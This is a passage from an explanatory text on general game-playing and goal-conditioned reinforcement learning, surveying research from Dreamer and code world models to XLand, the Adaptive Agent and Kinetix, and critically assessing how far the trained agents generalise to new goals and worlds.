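Dreamer was also the first system to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without recordings of human play. A reward for diamonds alone would have been very hard to learn from, since a beginner almost never finds one. The researchers therefore rewarded each of twelve milestones, including a log, a wooden pickaxe, an iron pickaxe and finally a diamond. Dreamer learned the behaviour itself, but the researchers specified the order in which a player needs the items.

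Dreamer 4 (2025) learned a world model of Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and practised only inside that model. It then found diamonds in the real game in 0.7% of attempts. That rate is low, but getting a diamond can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

Except for Dreamer 4, which learned several tasks together, each of these trained programs has one fixed goal, like the first program in the two-room world. The training method is general, but a new goal requires training again. CadiaPlayer, by contrast, can switch from checkers to Othello as soon as it receives the new rules.

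The answer arguably depends on what counts as the program. AlphaZero's whole learning procedure can also take a new game and work towards winning it, with nine hours to prepare instead of 90 seconds. CadiaPlayer has to learn about each game too, since it starts every match with an empty tree. The learning algorithm is therefore a real achievement in generality. The trained chess network doesn't share that generality, however, and people still had to encode each game's board and moves for AlphaZero, whereas a GDL player gets them from the rules.

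### Rules that a language model turns into code

A GDL player needs someone to translate the rules into logic first. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025), a language model does this job. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a game's rules in English and records of five games played at random. The model wrote a Python program, called a code world model, that lists the legal moves, computes the next state and keeps score. Tree search then used this program to choose moves, with 1,000 simulations per move.

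The first version of the code was often wrong, so the researchers turned each step of the recorded games into an automatic test. They sent the error messages back to the language model until the code passed every test or the model ran out of attempts. For games with hidden cards, the model also wrote a function that guesses the hidden cards from what the player has seen so far, so that the search could run its simulations from these guesses.

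Lehrach and colleagues tested the method on ten games, four of which they invented so that the games could not have been in the model's training data. The opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received the same rules and sample games but chose its moves directly. In the five games without hidden information (tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, backgammon and new variants of tic-tac-toe and chess), the search player beat Gemini every time and was about as strong as a search player using the true game code. In the five games with hidden information, it matched or beat Gemini in four and lost in Hand of War, one of the invented games.

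Gin rummy shows why the win record alone is misleading. Even after 500 calls to the language model, the code predicted fewer than 80% of test steps correctly, probably because the scoring has so many stages. The search player still did well, but only because Gemini played very badly and often forfeited. For Leduc poker, a very simple form of poker, the model needed fewer than five calls on average.

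Passing the tests does not guarantee that the code is good enough to play from. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studied a small war game in which the side with more material wins if the game reaches its move limit. This rule decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A code world model without the rule could pass every test and be right about more than 98% of the positions the search visited. Yet a player using this model scored 40% against a player with the true rules, compared with 49.5% in an equal match.

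If a rule matters in a fraction r of random games, the chance that N sample games all miss it is (1 − r)ᴺ. Five games would all miss this rule 88% of the time, and 100 games would all miss it 8% of the time. The GPT-5.4 models that Aguilar Martín tested failed to work out the missing rule even from examples that showed its effect, so more examples did not solve the problem. The models translated the rules they were given, so the method depends heavily on a complete rulebook.

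Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the computing the approach needs in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*. They used a set of 30 games to train a small model, with three billion parameters, to write such code. After training, the model wrote valid programs more often, but games with hidden information remained difficult.

A language model can also write code for only the rules it tends to break. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) note that illegal moves caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in one chess competition. They had the model write code to check its own moves and correct that code whenever the game rejected a move. This eliminated illegal moves in tests on 145 text games. In 16 two-player games, Flash with these checks won 56% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost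 38%. But each game needed its own code, so the code is task-specific, like the heuristics that language models write for planners.

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to improve the search itself. Gemini 3.5 Flash proposed changes to the code that selects moves and passes results back up the search tree, and the researchers kept versions that did well across 50 training games. One of the resulting programs increases the exploration bonus when there are more legal moves, and also when information is hidden.

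The new search methods were then tested on 19 held-out games and on 360 games whose English rules a language model had turned into code. Every method had the same game-specific advice, so any difference came from the search. With 50 milliseconds per move, the new methods ranked above AlphaZero's selection rule in 62% of the held-out games and 70% of the 360 translated games. When trained neural networks supplied the advice, there was no clear difference.

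Specialised programs were still much stronger. Even with advice a language model had developed for each game, the new methods lost nearly every game against dedicated engines at medium or high difficulty. Against the engines' easiest settings, they scored 32–41% in Othello, but at most 10% in Go on a small board and 7% in chess. Li and colleagues conclude that better search makes good use of the available knowledge for evaluating positions but cannot make up for missing knowledge.

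## How can a learned policy take its goal as an input?

A chess network has only one goal because its training rewarded only winning at chess. A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as an input alongside the observation, so one trained network can pursue many goals. It computes each action directly from these two inputs, so it doesn't need to search when given a new goal.

### One value function for many goals

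Many learning agents use a value function V(s), which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from state s onwards. Later rewards usually count for less. Suppose the door in the two-room world is open, the robot wants to reach square 7 of the middle row, and its reward of 1 is multiplied by 0.9 for each step it takes. Square 7 then has a value of 1, square 6 has 0.9, square 5 has 0.81 and square 4 has 0.73. A robot on square 5 compares squares 4 and 6 and moves to 6 because its value is higher.

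These values are useless if the goal changes to square 1. An earlier system, Horde (2011), learned a separate value function for every goal. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced these with a single function, V(s, g), which takes the goal g as a second input. In the example, V(s, g) is 0.9 to the power of the distance between s and g. If the robot is on square 5 and its goal is square 1, V(4, 1) is 0.73 and V(6, 1) is 0.59, so it moves to square 4. A related function, Q(s, a, g), gives the value of taking action a first, so the robot doesn't need a description of where each action leads.

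A large world has too many pairs of states and goals to list, so a neural network has to estimate the values. In one of Schaul and colleagues' designs, one network turns the state into a short list of numbers and another turns the goal into a list of the same length. The estimated value is the dot product of the two lists, which is found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Similar goals get similar lists, so the networks can estimate values for goals they have never trained on.

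The researchers tested this on a grid of four rooms. They trained the network only on goals in three rooms, and it could then also guide an agent to goals in the fourth. However, the training had included the fourth room's squares as states, though not as goals, and the design let the network apply what it had learned about states to goals. The researchers also supplied the correct values for the training pairs, which an agent normally has to work out from its rewards.

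### Learning from failed attempts

The simplest reward for reaching a goal is sparse: it depends only on success or failure, so it is easy to specify but hard to learn from. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit. In every episode the agent gets a random starting row, a random target row and n steps, and its reward is −1 on each step until the row matches the target.

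With n = 40 there are 2⁴⁰ possible rows, or about 1.1 trillion. An episode passes through at most 41 of them, so an untrained agent's chance of hitting the target is at most 41 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in 27 billion. Even in a million episodes, every reward would almost certainly be −1, and the agent can't learn which actions are better if they all get the same score. Encouraging it to explore would not help much, because it already sees plenty of different rows and there are too many to try.

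Hindsight experience replay is a way to learn from the failures. Suppose the agent starts at 0000, its target is 1011, and it flips the second, fourth, second and third bits:

| Row after the flip | Reward if the goal is 1011 | Reward if the goal is 0011 |
|---|---|---|
| 0100 | −1 | −1 |
| 0101 | −1 | −1 |
| 0001 | −1 | −1 |
| 0011 | −1 | 0 |

The attempt failed, but it would have succeeded if the goal had been 0011. The method stores the episode twice, once with the original goal and once with the row the agent reached as the goal. From the second copy, the agent can learn that flipping the third bit of 0001 is a good move when the goal is 0011. The relabelling is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do. It requires an "off-policy" learning algorithm, meaning one that can learn from actions that a different policy chose.

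After enough relabelled episodes, the network can reach targets that it never reached in training. Andrychowicz and colleagues' agent easily solved the task up to n = 50 with relabelling, but only up to n = 13 without it. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) found a similar pattern with a different learning algorithm. Methods without hindsight performed well with 8 bits, but hindsight became important at 16.

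Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a target position. The standard algorithm learned none of these tasks, but with relabelling it learned all three almost perfectly. A common alternative to relabelling is to design a more informative reward, such as one based on the distance to the target. The researchers tried several simple rewards of this kind, and all failed. Sometimes the arm learned not to touch the box at all, because a clumsy push would lower its reward. Such rewards can work, but designing them usually takes a lot of knowledge about the particular task.

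Relabelling is a general method for making learning easier, but the researchers still had to do some preparation for these tasks. They defined a goal as a position for the object and wrote a function that reads this position off any state. For the lifting task, they also started half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper, though they later found this unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table.

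Relabelling only teaches an agent about states it has reached. If the robot in the two-room world never carries the key to the door, none of its relabelled episodes will have a lit lamp as their goal. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) notes that the chance of reaching a goal by random exploration falls exponentially with the goal's distance. Newer methods such as *GCHR* (2025) still build on relabelling.

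### From target states to arbitrary rewards

An agent trained to reach target states can't accept a goal like "go to whichever of these two squares is nearer" or "go there but avoid the wet floor". Both are easy to express as rewards. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2019) presents policies for rewards that are weighted sums of features, but a person has to choose the features before training. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) removes this requirement with a method called forward-backward representations.

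The method relies on separating what a policy does from how good it is. For a policy π, let M(s, a, s′) be the number of future visits to state s′ that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. Later visits count for less, by a factor γ per step. M doesn't depend on any reward. Once someone specifies a reward r(s′) for each state, the value of action a is the sum of the visits multiplied by the rewards:

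Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) r(s′)

M is far too large to store, so the method approximates it with a product of two lists of numbers (vectors), F and B:

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ρ(s′)

F describes where the agent is likely to go from here, and B describes how it can get to s′. The term ρ(s′) is how often s′ occurs in the training data. The vector z selects one policy from a whole family, because each policy visits different states. If we put this product into the first equation, everything that involves the reward collects into one vector:

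Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · z_r, where z_r is the average of r(s′)B(s′) over the training data

The last step is to define the policy for z as always picking the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. When z is z_r, this product is the policy's own value for the reward r. The policy therefore always picks the best action according to its own values, which makes it optimal.

Training needs no rewards. It uses recorded steps and randomly chosen vectors z, and adjusts F and B so that the visits expected from now on come closer to equalling the visit on the next step plus γ times the visits expected after that. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this "pseudo reward-free" because each z stands for some task.

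*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) uses a three-state world that can be pictured as a hall with one-way doors to a left room and a right room. A robot in the hall can stay there or go through either door, but it can never leave a room. Suppose that γ = 0.5 and that each state makes up a third of the data. A robot that goes left then spends every later step in the left room, which gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 discounted visits.

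Three numbers per vector are enough here. If B is (3, 0, 0) for the hall, (0, 3, 0) for the left room and (0, 0, 3) for the right room, F is simply the list of expected visits, and z_r is the list of rewards. Suppose a user offers 1 per visit to the left room and 3 per visit to the right room, so that z_r = (0, 1, 3):

| First action | F: visits to hall, left, right | F · z_r |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | (1, 0, 1) | 3 |
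| Go left | (0, 2, 0) | 2 |
| Go right | (0, 0, 2) | 6 |

The robot goes right. The first row contains a visit to the right room because the robot would go there on its next move. If the user changes the rewards to 1 for the left room and −1 for the right room, z_r becomes (0, 1, −1). Going left now scores 2, going right scores −2, and staying scores 1 because the robot would go left on its next move. The robot now goes left, without any training or search.

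Goals can also be combined. Touati and Ollivier subtracted a multiple of a forbidden place's B from a target's B to send an agent to the target while avoiding the forbidden place. They added the B vectors of two targets to send it to the nearer one. Both methods worked in example paths from mazes, a robot arm and a version of the video game Ms. Pac-Man, but the researchers did not measure success rates for these tasks. They did measure success rates on ordinary target states, where the method matched agents trained specifically to reach targets.

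### What short vectors lose

Suppose the vectors in the three-state world had only two numbers, and training had used one for the hall and the other for both rooms. The left and right rooms would then have the same B. A reward of 1 for one room and −1 for the other would average out to z_r = (0, 0), and every action would score 0, so the scores would not favour either door.

Zheng and colleagues proved that if rewards can depend on both state and action, an exact representation needs at least as many numbers per vector as there are state-action pairs. The two-room world has 1,520 states and seven actions, so its vectors would need 10,640 numbers. A world with continuous positions would need infinitely many. With shorter vectors, some rewards lead to arbitrarily large errors in the predicted values. This doesn't contradict Touati and Ollivier's guarantee that the loss is proportional to the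 error in F and B, because their bound also grows with the size of the largest reward.

In practice, much shorter vectors can work well for the goals people care about. Around 100 numbers were enough to steer Ms. Pac-Man to places on the screen, although the researchers had specified in advance that only her position would matter. Shorter vectors tend to lose fine detail first. In a maze, an agent using 25 numbers per vector often stopped right next to its goal, while 75 numbers specified the goal much more precisely. *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025) describes a later variant that encodes a task in stages, so that the finer details can depend on the coarser ones.

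Training is also unstable, because F depends on the policy and the policy depends on F. Even in the three-state world, Zheng and colleagues found that the method had not settled on an exact solution after 100,000 training steps. Their simpler version learns F and B only for the behaviour already in the data, then picks the action that would be best if the agent behaved as in the data from then on. The simpler version converged to errors below one in a million within 40,000 steps.

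The simpler version also scored higher than the original in eight of ten larger domains. With a simulated four-legged robot, for example, the score rose from 246 to 645. But the simpler version only improves on the recorded behaviour by one step, so it can miss a plan that works only if the agent also behaves differently later.

### A humanoid that accepts rewards, poses and motions

*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta Motivo, which applies forward-backward representations to a simulated human body with 23 moving parts. Meta Motivo accepts three kinds of goal and turns each into a vector z. For a reward, it averages r(s)B(s) over a sample of states. For a pose, it uses the B of that pose. For a motion to imitate, it averages B over the frames of the motion.

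Random exploration is a poor way to learn to control such a body because most random movements end in a fall. Tirinzoni and colleagues therefore also used 8,902 recordings of human movement, about 29 hours' worth. The recordings show body positions but not the muscle forces or motor commands that produced them. A second network learned to distinguish the humanoid's movements from the recorded ones, and the humanoid received extra reward when its movements resembled the recordings. Training ran for 30 million steps in the simulator.

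The researchers then tested it on 45 rewards, 50 poses and 990 held-out motions. For comparison, they trained a separate policy from scratch for each reward, pose or motion. They also trained a larger version of Meta Motivo, with 288 million parameters instead of 25 million:

| Test | Meta Motivo | Larger version | Separate policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total reward | 152 | 180 | 250 |
| Poses reached | 48% | 66% | 98% |
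| Held-out motions followed | 83% | 84% | 94% |

Reward scores understate how well Meta Motivo performs. When 50 people watched clips of the smaller version and the separately trained policies, they judged that both did what the reward was meant to produce about equally often. They found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of comparisons and the separate policy in 4%. A reward for moving forward doesn't specify how to move. The recordings supply this information, so although they are not task-specific code, they partly replace a more detailed reward.

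A planner that could try out actions in the simulator earned 18% more reward than the smaller version of Meta Motivo. But it needed at least 30 minutes for an episode of 300 steps, whereas Meta Motivo needed 12 seconds, including the time to turn the reward into a vector. A goal-conditioned policy trained only to reach target states followed more of the held-out motions than Meta Motivo (91%) and reached slightly fewer poses (44%), but it can't take a reward as its goal.

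Meta Motivo has trouble with movements that are rare in the recordings, especially those on the ground, and it sometimes falls or stands up unnaturally. The researchers had removed recordings of people handling objects, and the humanoid senses only its own body, so it can raise an arm but can't pick up a cup or find its way through a building. It also doesn't accept goals written as sentences. *OMG* (2026), which also discusses a successor called BFM-Zero, deals with this by adding a separate system that turns language into motions for a humanoid to follow.

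### Distant goals and deeper networks

A policy that accepts any state as a goal may still be unable to reach most of them. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *OGBench*, created a benchmark to test this with 85 sets of recorded behaviour. A program has to learn from the recordings alone, without acting in the world, and then reach five test goals per task. The researchers tried six learning methods, and the best success rates varied enormously:

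| Task | Best of six methods |
|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a medium maze | 96% |
| Four-legged robot in a giant maze | 65% |
| Four-legged robot in a giant maze, short recordings only | 2% |
| Humanoid in a giant maze | 12% |
| Robot arm arranging one cube | 68% |
| Robot arm arranging two cubes | 40% |
| Robot arm arranging four cubes | 0% |
| Button puzzle with 3 × 3 buttons | 95% |
| Button puzzle with 4 × 5 buttons | 14% |

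The second and third rows use the same maze. In the third, each recording covers only a short stretch, so the program has to combine as many as eight stretches to reach the goal. In the button puzzles, a robot arm presses buttons, and each press changes the colour of that button and its neighbours. The recordings show random presses, and the program has to produce a particular pattern. With 4 × 5 buttons there are over a million patterns, so it can't rely on having seen the right one.

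OGBench is still in use, for example in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026), which turns its goals into separate tasks with fixed rewards. Methods that accept arbitrary rewards do noticeably worse on OGBench. When Zheng and colleagues tested forward-backward representations on the single-cube task, the original method scored 2% and their simpler version 3%. In a large maze with the four-legged robot, the two scored 25% and 30%, whereas Park and colleagues' best goal-reaching method scored 91%. The studies' set-ups differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that accepting more kinds of goal reduces performance. Zheng and colleagues suspect that a reward for a single state suits their method particularly poorly, because only one B vector then contributes to z.

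Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, got much better results by increasing network depth from the two to five layers typical for this kind of learning to as many as 1,024. In their method, contrastive reinforcement learning, a critic learns to tell which future states come from the same episode as the present state and action, and the policy learns to choose actions that the critic associates with the goal. The agent gets no demonstrations and no reward designed for the task.

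Networks of up to 64 layers spent 2 to 5 times as long near the goal as four-layer networks in robot-arm tasks, over 20 times as long in some long mazes and over 50 times as long in some humanoid tasks. Performance often jumped at a particular depth. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the goal. With 16 it walked, and with 256 it learned to get over a wall in its way. The deepest critic had 1,024 layers, but the policy network stayed at 512 because training otherwise became unstable.

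Performance improved partly because deeper critics represented the maze better. In a maze where the robot must first move away from the goal, the 4-layer critic gave high values to places close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between, while the 64-layer critic gave them to places along the route to the goal. Depth also helped agents combine short trips into long ones. When Wang and colleagues trained only on goals up to 3 units away, a 4-layer network could reach a goal 4 units away but none further, whereas a 64-layer network sometimes reached the furthest goal.

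Wang and colleagues found little evidence that deeper networks did better on OGBench, where the agent can't gather its own experience. In a separate experiment, a deep network that learned from a shallow network's experience did about as badly as a shallow one. Deeper networks seem to help partly because they explore better, which gives them more to learn from.

### Goals that these policies cannot accept

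In OGBench's main setting, a goal is a complete state. To make a lit lamp the goal, the user of the two-room robot would also have to specify where the robot should stand and where the key should be. Andrychowicz and colleagues' goals can leave out such details, but the researchers have to decide which ones before training. If an arm's goals specify only a box's position, the user can't tell it to turn the box upside down. Neither kind of goal can express preferences between outcomes or places to avoid on the way.

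Rewards can express both. They can also express the goal of keeping the lamp lit, which Covrigaru and Lindsay's sets of final states could not. The user gives a reward for every step on which the lamp is on. But in the methods above, the reward at each step depends only on the state (and possibly the action) at that step, not on what happened earlier. Suppose the robot should visit square 7 and then return to square 1. On square 4, it has to go right on the way out and left on the way back. If the state doesn't record whether the robot has already been to square 7, a policy that sees only the state and a fixed z will choose the same action both times.

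A person could give the robot square 7 as its goal and then change the goal to square 1 when it arrives, but the person would then be choosing the order. After training on many examples, some other agents accept ordinary sentences or logical formulas that can specify an order. A trained policy can also work in a world that closely resembles the one it trained in. Andrychowicz and colleagues moved their box-lifting policy from the simulator to a physical robot, where it succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after they retrained it with small random errors in its observations. But the goal input can't express new rules, so changing the goal can't give the policy the information that a door now needs a lever instead of a key.

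## Does practice on many tasks carry over to new ones?

A robot trained only on doors with keys won't have learned what to do with a lever, but one trained in thousands of different worlds might have learned to try things out. DeepMind made the first large test of this idea in *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021). DeepMind's AlphaZero had to train from scratch for every game, and the paper attributes this kind of limitation largely to a shortage of training tasks. The researchers therefore built XLand, a simulated environment in which a program generates the tasks.

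### What makes up an XLand task

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) built each task from a world, a goal for every player, and policies for the other players.

The world is a walled 3D arena with floors at several heights and ramps between them. It contains cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Up to three players can walk around and pick up the objects. Each player has a gadget that either freezes an object in place for five seconds or removes an object or player for three seconds.

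Goals use four relations: near, on, see and hold. Applied to the objects, players and coloured floors, these give 212 basic statements, such as "I am holding the purple sphere". A goal joins statements with "and", "or" and "not", for example:

(I hold the purple sphere AND I am near the yellow sphere) OR (I see the opponent AND the opponent is NOT holding the yellow sphere)

The agent receives a reward of 1 on every step at which its goal is true. If each statement counts as 1 when true and 0 when false, the reward is:

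r = max over the options of (min over the statements in that option)

Suppose the agent holds the purple sphere but is far from the yellow one. The first option is min(1, 0) = 0. If the agent also sees an empty-handed opponent, the second option is min(1, 1) = 1, so the reward for that step is 1. A game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes at normal speed, so the highest possible score is 900.

This notation can express familiar games briefly. In hide and seek, the seeker's goal is "I see the opponent" and the hider's is "the opponent does not see me". If each goal can have up to three options of three statements each, there are more than 10¹⁸ different goals and 10³⁷ two-player games.

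The agent sees the arena from its own position and receives its goal in coded form. It doesn't see the other players' goals or its own reward, so it has to recognise from the images whether it has succeeded.

### Choosing tasks of the right difficulty

Most randomly generated tasks are useless for training. If the agent never scores, it has nothing to learn from, and if any behaviour scores well, it has nothing to learn. Stooke and colleagues therefore tested each new task on the agent and on a player that acts at random, with ten games each. They give example thresholds that would accept a task only if:

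- the random player averages less than 5 points out of 900;
- the agent beats the random player by at least 2 points in all ten games;
- the agent never scores more than 450.

The agent then trained on tasks it could already do a little, but not well. The thresholds for selecting these tasks also changed during training. The researchers trained several agents side by side, each with its own thresholds. Occasionally, they replaced a weaker agent with a copy of a stronger one and made small random changes to the copy's thresholds. The selected tasks gradually became harder, with stronger opponents and more relations to change before the first reward.

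Training is still hard to start, because an untrained agent scores on almost nothing. In the first two of five "generations", the agent therefore received a reward for making its goal true, then another for making it false again, and so on. This taught it to move things about. Each later generation began by imitating the best agent of the one before. From the third generation on, the agents trained on the ordinary reward.

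Agents in the final generation each trained for 200 billion steps, which would take more than 800 years at normal speed. According to DeepMind, the agents encountered 3.4 million different tasks, made from about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds. When Stooke and colleagues switched off the selection of training tasks in one experiment, the score that the agent reached or exceeded in nine out of ten test games fell by about 65%.

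### Results on held-out tasks

The main test used 1,678 combinations of a game and a world, each with seven different co-players. The generator had excluded these games from training, along with versions that differed only in the colours of the objects.

The final agent scored at least one point in 95% of the tasks. Stooke and colleagues looked at the rest and found that a person could not have scored in them either. Some required the opponent to hold an object, which no player can force another to do.

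One point out of 900 is a low threshold, however. The researchers also compared the agent's scores with those of the best mixture of previously trained agents, and its median score was 112% of theirs. It usually did better than its predecessors, but this doesn't show that it played well by human standards. The researchers reported percentiles as well as the median because an average can hide complete failure on a minority of tasks.

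They also made 42 tasks by hand, including hide and seek, capture the flag and king of the hill. The agent scored in 36 of them and got nothing in these six:

| Task | What the agent had to do |
|---|---|
| Find Cube With Teaser | Reach a cube that it can see but cannot walk straight to |
| Make Follow Easy | Lead another player to a floor of a certain colour |
| Make Follow Hard | The same, with a smaller and higher floor |
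| Sheep Herder | Make another player stand near certain objects |
| Tool Use Climb 1 | Use objects to climb to a higher floor |
| Tool Use Gap 2 | Reach an object across a wide gap |

The agent scores in every generated evaluation task that people can solve, but not in all the other evaluation tasks, although the paper's summary makes the claim for all of them. In the "Make Follow" tasks, the other player follows the agent, so the agent only has to walk to the right floor. But nobody tells it this, and it never experiments with the other player's behaviour to find out. In the gap task, it falls into a chasm and can't get out, whereas it could escape from anywhere in the training worlds.

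The result for climbing is unclear. Stooke and colleagues list the task as a failure, but also describe an episode in which the agent reached a higher floor without a ramp. It threw objects until a slab came to rest against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. They acknowledge that the throwing may just be what the agent does when nothing else has worked. DeepMind likewise says such behaviour often looks accidental, though it happens consistently.

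A puzzle with three cubes shows trial and error more clearly. The black and yellow cubes both had to be near the purple one but not near each other, so the purple cube had to go in the middle. The agent pushed the cubes together, looked at them, and rearranged them several times. After about 50 seconds it found a correct arrangement and stopped. Since it couldn't see its reward, it must have had some way of recognising success. As further evidence of this, Stooke and colleagues could tell from the network's internal activity whether the goal was currently true.

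The agent also coped when its goal changed in the middle of a game, which had never happened in training. It scored almost as well on the new goal as an agent whose memory was wiped at the moment of the change. The test used only goals with a single statement, but it shows that the agent takes account of its goal as it acts and doesn't just settle on a plan at the start.

### Several attempts at the same unknown task

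A player that doesn't know a world's rules will often fail at first, however capable it is. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), also at DeepMind, make this point in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. They trained an agent called the Adaptive Agent (AdA) to improve over several attempts.

The researchers first added rules to XLand that transform objects. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might disappear and be replaced by a purple cube. The task can hide all or part of a rule from the agent. If the goal is to hold a purple cube and the arena has none, the agent has to find out which objects to combine, and a wrong combination may use up something it needs.

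Each attempt, or trial, lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then resets, but the agent keeps its memory of what happened. In training, the agent had one to six trials at each task before the researchers cleared its memory and gave it a new task. Unlike the earlier XLand agent, it also receives its previous reward as an input.

This is a form of meta-reinforcement learning, in which training teaches an agent how to learn. During training, the reward gradually changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. After training, the weights stay fixed, so if the agent does better on its third trial than on its first, only the contents of its memory can have changed.

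Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator as its training tasks. Its scores improved with more trials on over 80% of them, and kept improving past the six trials it had in training. On its first trial, it did as well as an agent trained only for single attempts, so learning to adapt didn't make its first attempts worse.

In one hand-made task, AdA used its first trials to test combinations of objects, which led either to the solution or to a dead end. After finding the solution, AdA repeated it more efficiently. When given eight trials, its score on the last one was close to that of a version whose weights the researchers had trained further on the hand-made tasks.

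The researchers also compared AdA with people on 30 hand-made tasks. Both improved from trial to trial, AdA at least as steeply as the people, especially over the first few trials. The people complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the researchers also rescaled each side's results by its own best score. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how fast each side improved than of which played better. AdA had also trained for 100 billion steps on this family of tasks beforehand, so the claim that it adapts as quickly as people applies only to the minutes of the test.

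People and AdA performed similarly on most of the tasks. People could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA couldn't. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand. AdA did better than people on a task that probably required very precise control.

### What the adaptation depends on

Bauer and colleagues varied one part of the system at a time to see what mattered:

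| What they varied | What they found |
|---|---|
| Type of memory | A simple recurrent network, which compresses the past into one running summary, did not adapt. Networks that could look back at particular past moments did. |
| Length of memory | Scores rose as the theoretical span of the memory grew from 600 to 4,200 steps. |
| Size of the main network | Scores rose between 6 million and 265 million parameters, most clearly when the agent had many trials. |
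| Number of training tasks | A pool of 25 billion tasks gave better results than a pool of 200 million. |
| Choice of tasks | Two methods of selecting tasks both did much better than random choice. |

The larger pool helped the larger network more, which suggests that big networks are more likely to overfit when there are too few tasks. The larger pool had ten times as many games and over twelve times as many worlds as the smaller one, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the games or the worlds made the difference. The researchers ran each comparison with only one random starting point, although they say that results varied little between runs.

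The better method of selecting tasks, prioritised level replay, estimates the agent's regret on each task, which is the gap between the best possible score and the agent's own. The method keeps an archive of the tasks with the highest estimates and trains the agent on them. It occasionally tries a random new task, which replaces the lowest-ranked one in the archive if its estimate is higher. Bauer and colleagues counted regret only on the last trial, so that the archive would favour tasks that the agent still couldn't do well after several attempts. The selected tasks were simple at first and became more complex as the agent improved, though the system wasn't programmed to start with simple ones.

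### One goal in many worlds

Some later projects keep the goal the same and vary only the world. *Kinetix* (2024) uses two-dimensional physics puzzles whose levels may contain wheels, motors, thrusters and loose shapes. The goal is always to make the green shape touch the blue one without touching a red one. Depending on the level, that may mean driving a car, controlling a robot arm or steering a rocket.

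The researchers generated tens of millions of levels at random and selected those with high "learnability", which is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. Learnability is 0 if the agent always fails or always succeeds, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. A level the agent solves 95% of the time scores only 0.0475. The formula has the same purpose as XLand's three thresholds but is much simpler.

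The trained agent could solve some human-designed levels it had never seen. Training it further on a particular level also worked better than training a new agent from scratch, and it learned to solve some levels that the new agent never did. But the aim never changes, so these results are evidence that practice carries over to new worlds, not to new goals.

*Remember to be Curious* (2026) describes an agent that explores buildings. The researchers trained it on 3D scans of 800 indoor scenes, rewarding it for reaching views that a model built from its earlier observations could not predict. On 100 new scenes from the same collection, it saw an average of 74.9% of each scene within 1,024 steps. On Gibson, a different collection made up mostly of offices, it saw 82.4% without further training.

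The Gibson scenes are probably easier, since all the earlier methods in the comparison also scored higher on them, so the agent's higher figure there doesn't show that it explores unfamiliar kinds of building better. It was slightly ahead of the best earlier method on both collections, which scored 74.6% on the first and 81.2% on Gibson. The agent could also explore scenes from an AI-generated 3D world, and with a little further training it learned to collect apples faster than an agent that started from scratch.

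### New combinations and new parts

XLand's held-out games are new combinations of statements that the agents had practised. Stooke and colleagues held out whole games and worlds, but not relations or types of object. With about 700,000 games and 212 statements, each statement would have appeared in about 3,300 games on average, even if each game had used only one.

The paper describes hide and seek as lying far outside the agent's training. The game as a whole was new, but the paper also notes that agents in training often had the goal of seeing the other player, while that player had a different goal. The seeker therefore had a lot of practice at seeking, though not against an opponent whose only aim was to hide.

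The results are good evidence that agents can learn to combine familiar parts. The 700,000 games are a tiny share of the 10³⁷ possible games, so the agents can't have succeeded by memorising a response to each one. They must have learned something about what "near", "hold" and "not" mean for their actions. Programmers build this ability into a planner, but these agents learned it by playing, and they work from images instead of an exact description of the world.

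There is much less evidence that agents can deal with new parts. The inescapable chasm was a new feature of the world, and the agent fell in. AdA failed when it had to use one object to move another, which it had hardly ever needed to do before. These are only a few examples, and the tasks may also have been harder in other ways. The slab that became a ramp is evidence the other way, since every upper floor in training was already accessible. But it is weak evidence, because it is a single success at a task that the paper also lists as a failure.

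DeepMind claims only that the agents are starting to be generally capable "within this task space". This fits Zhu's definition of a generalist agent, which requires good average performance across environments that share a common structure. An agent can meet that definition even if it never copes with a new kind of part.

Stooke and colleagues also answer the objection that 212 statements are too few. They say that nothing in their system depends on this particular list and that it would be easy to add more relations, objects and players. This is true, but someone would have to think of each addition before training. Chollet's standard is whether a system can handle what its developers did not foresee. A longer list would prepare the agents for more situations, but it would not show that they meet this standard.

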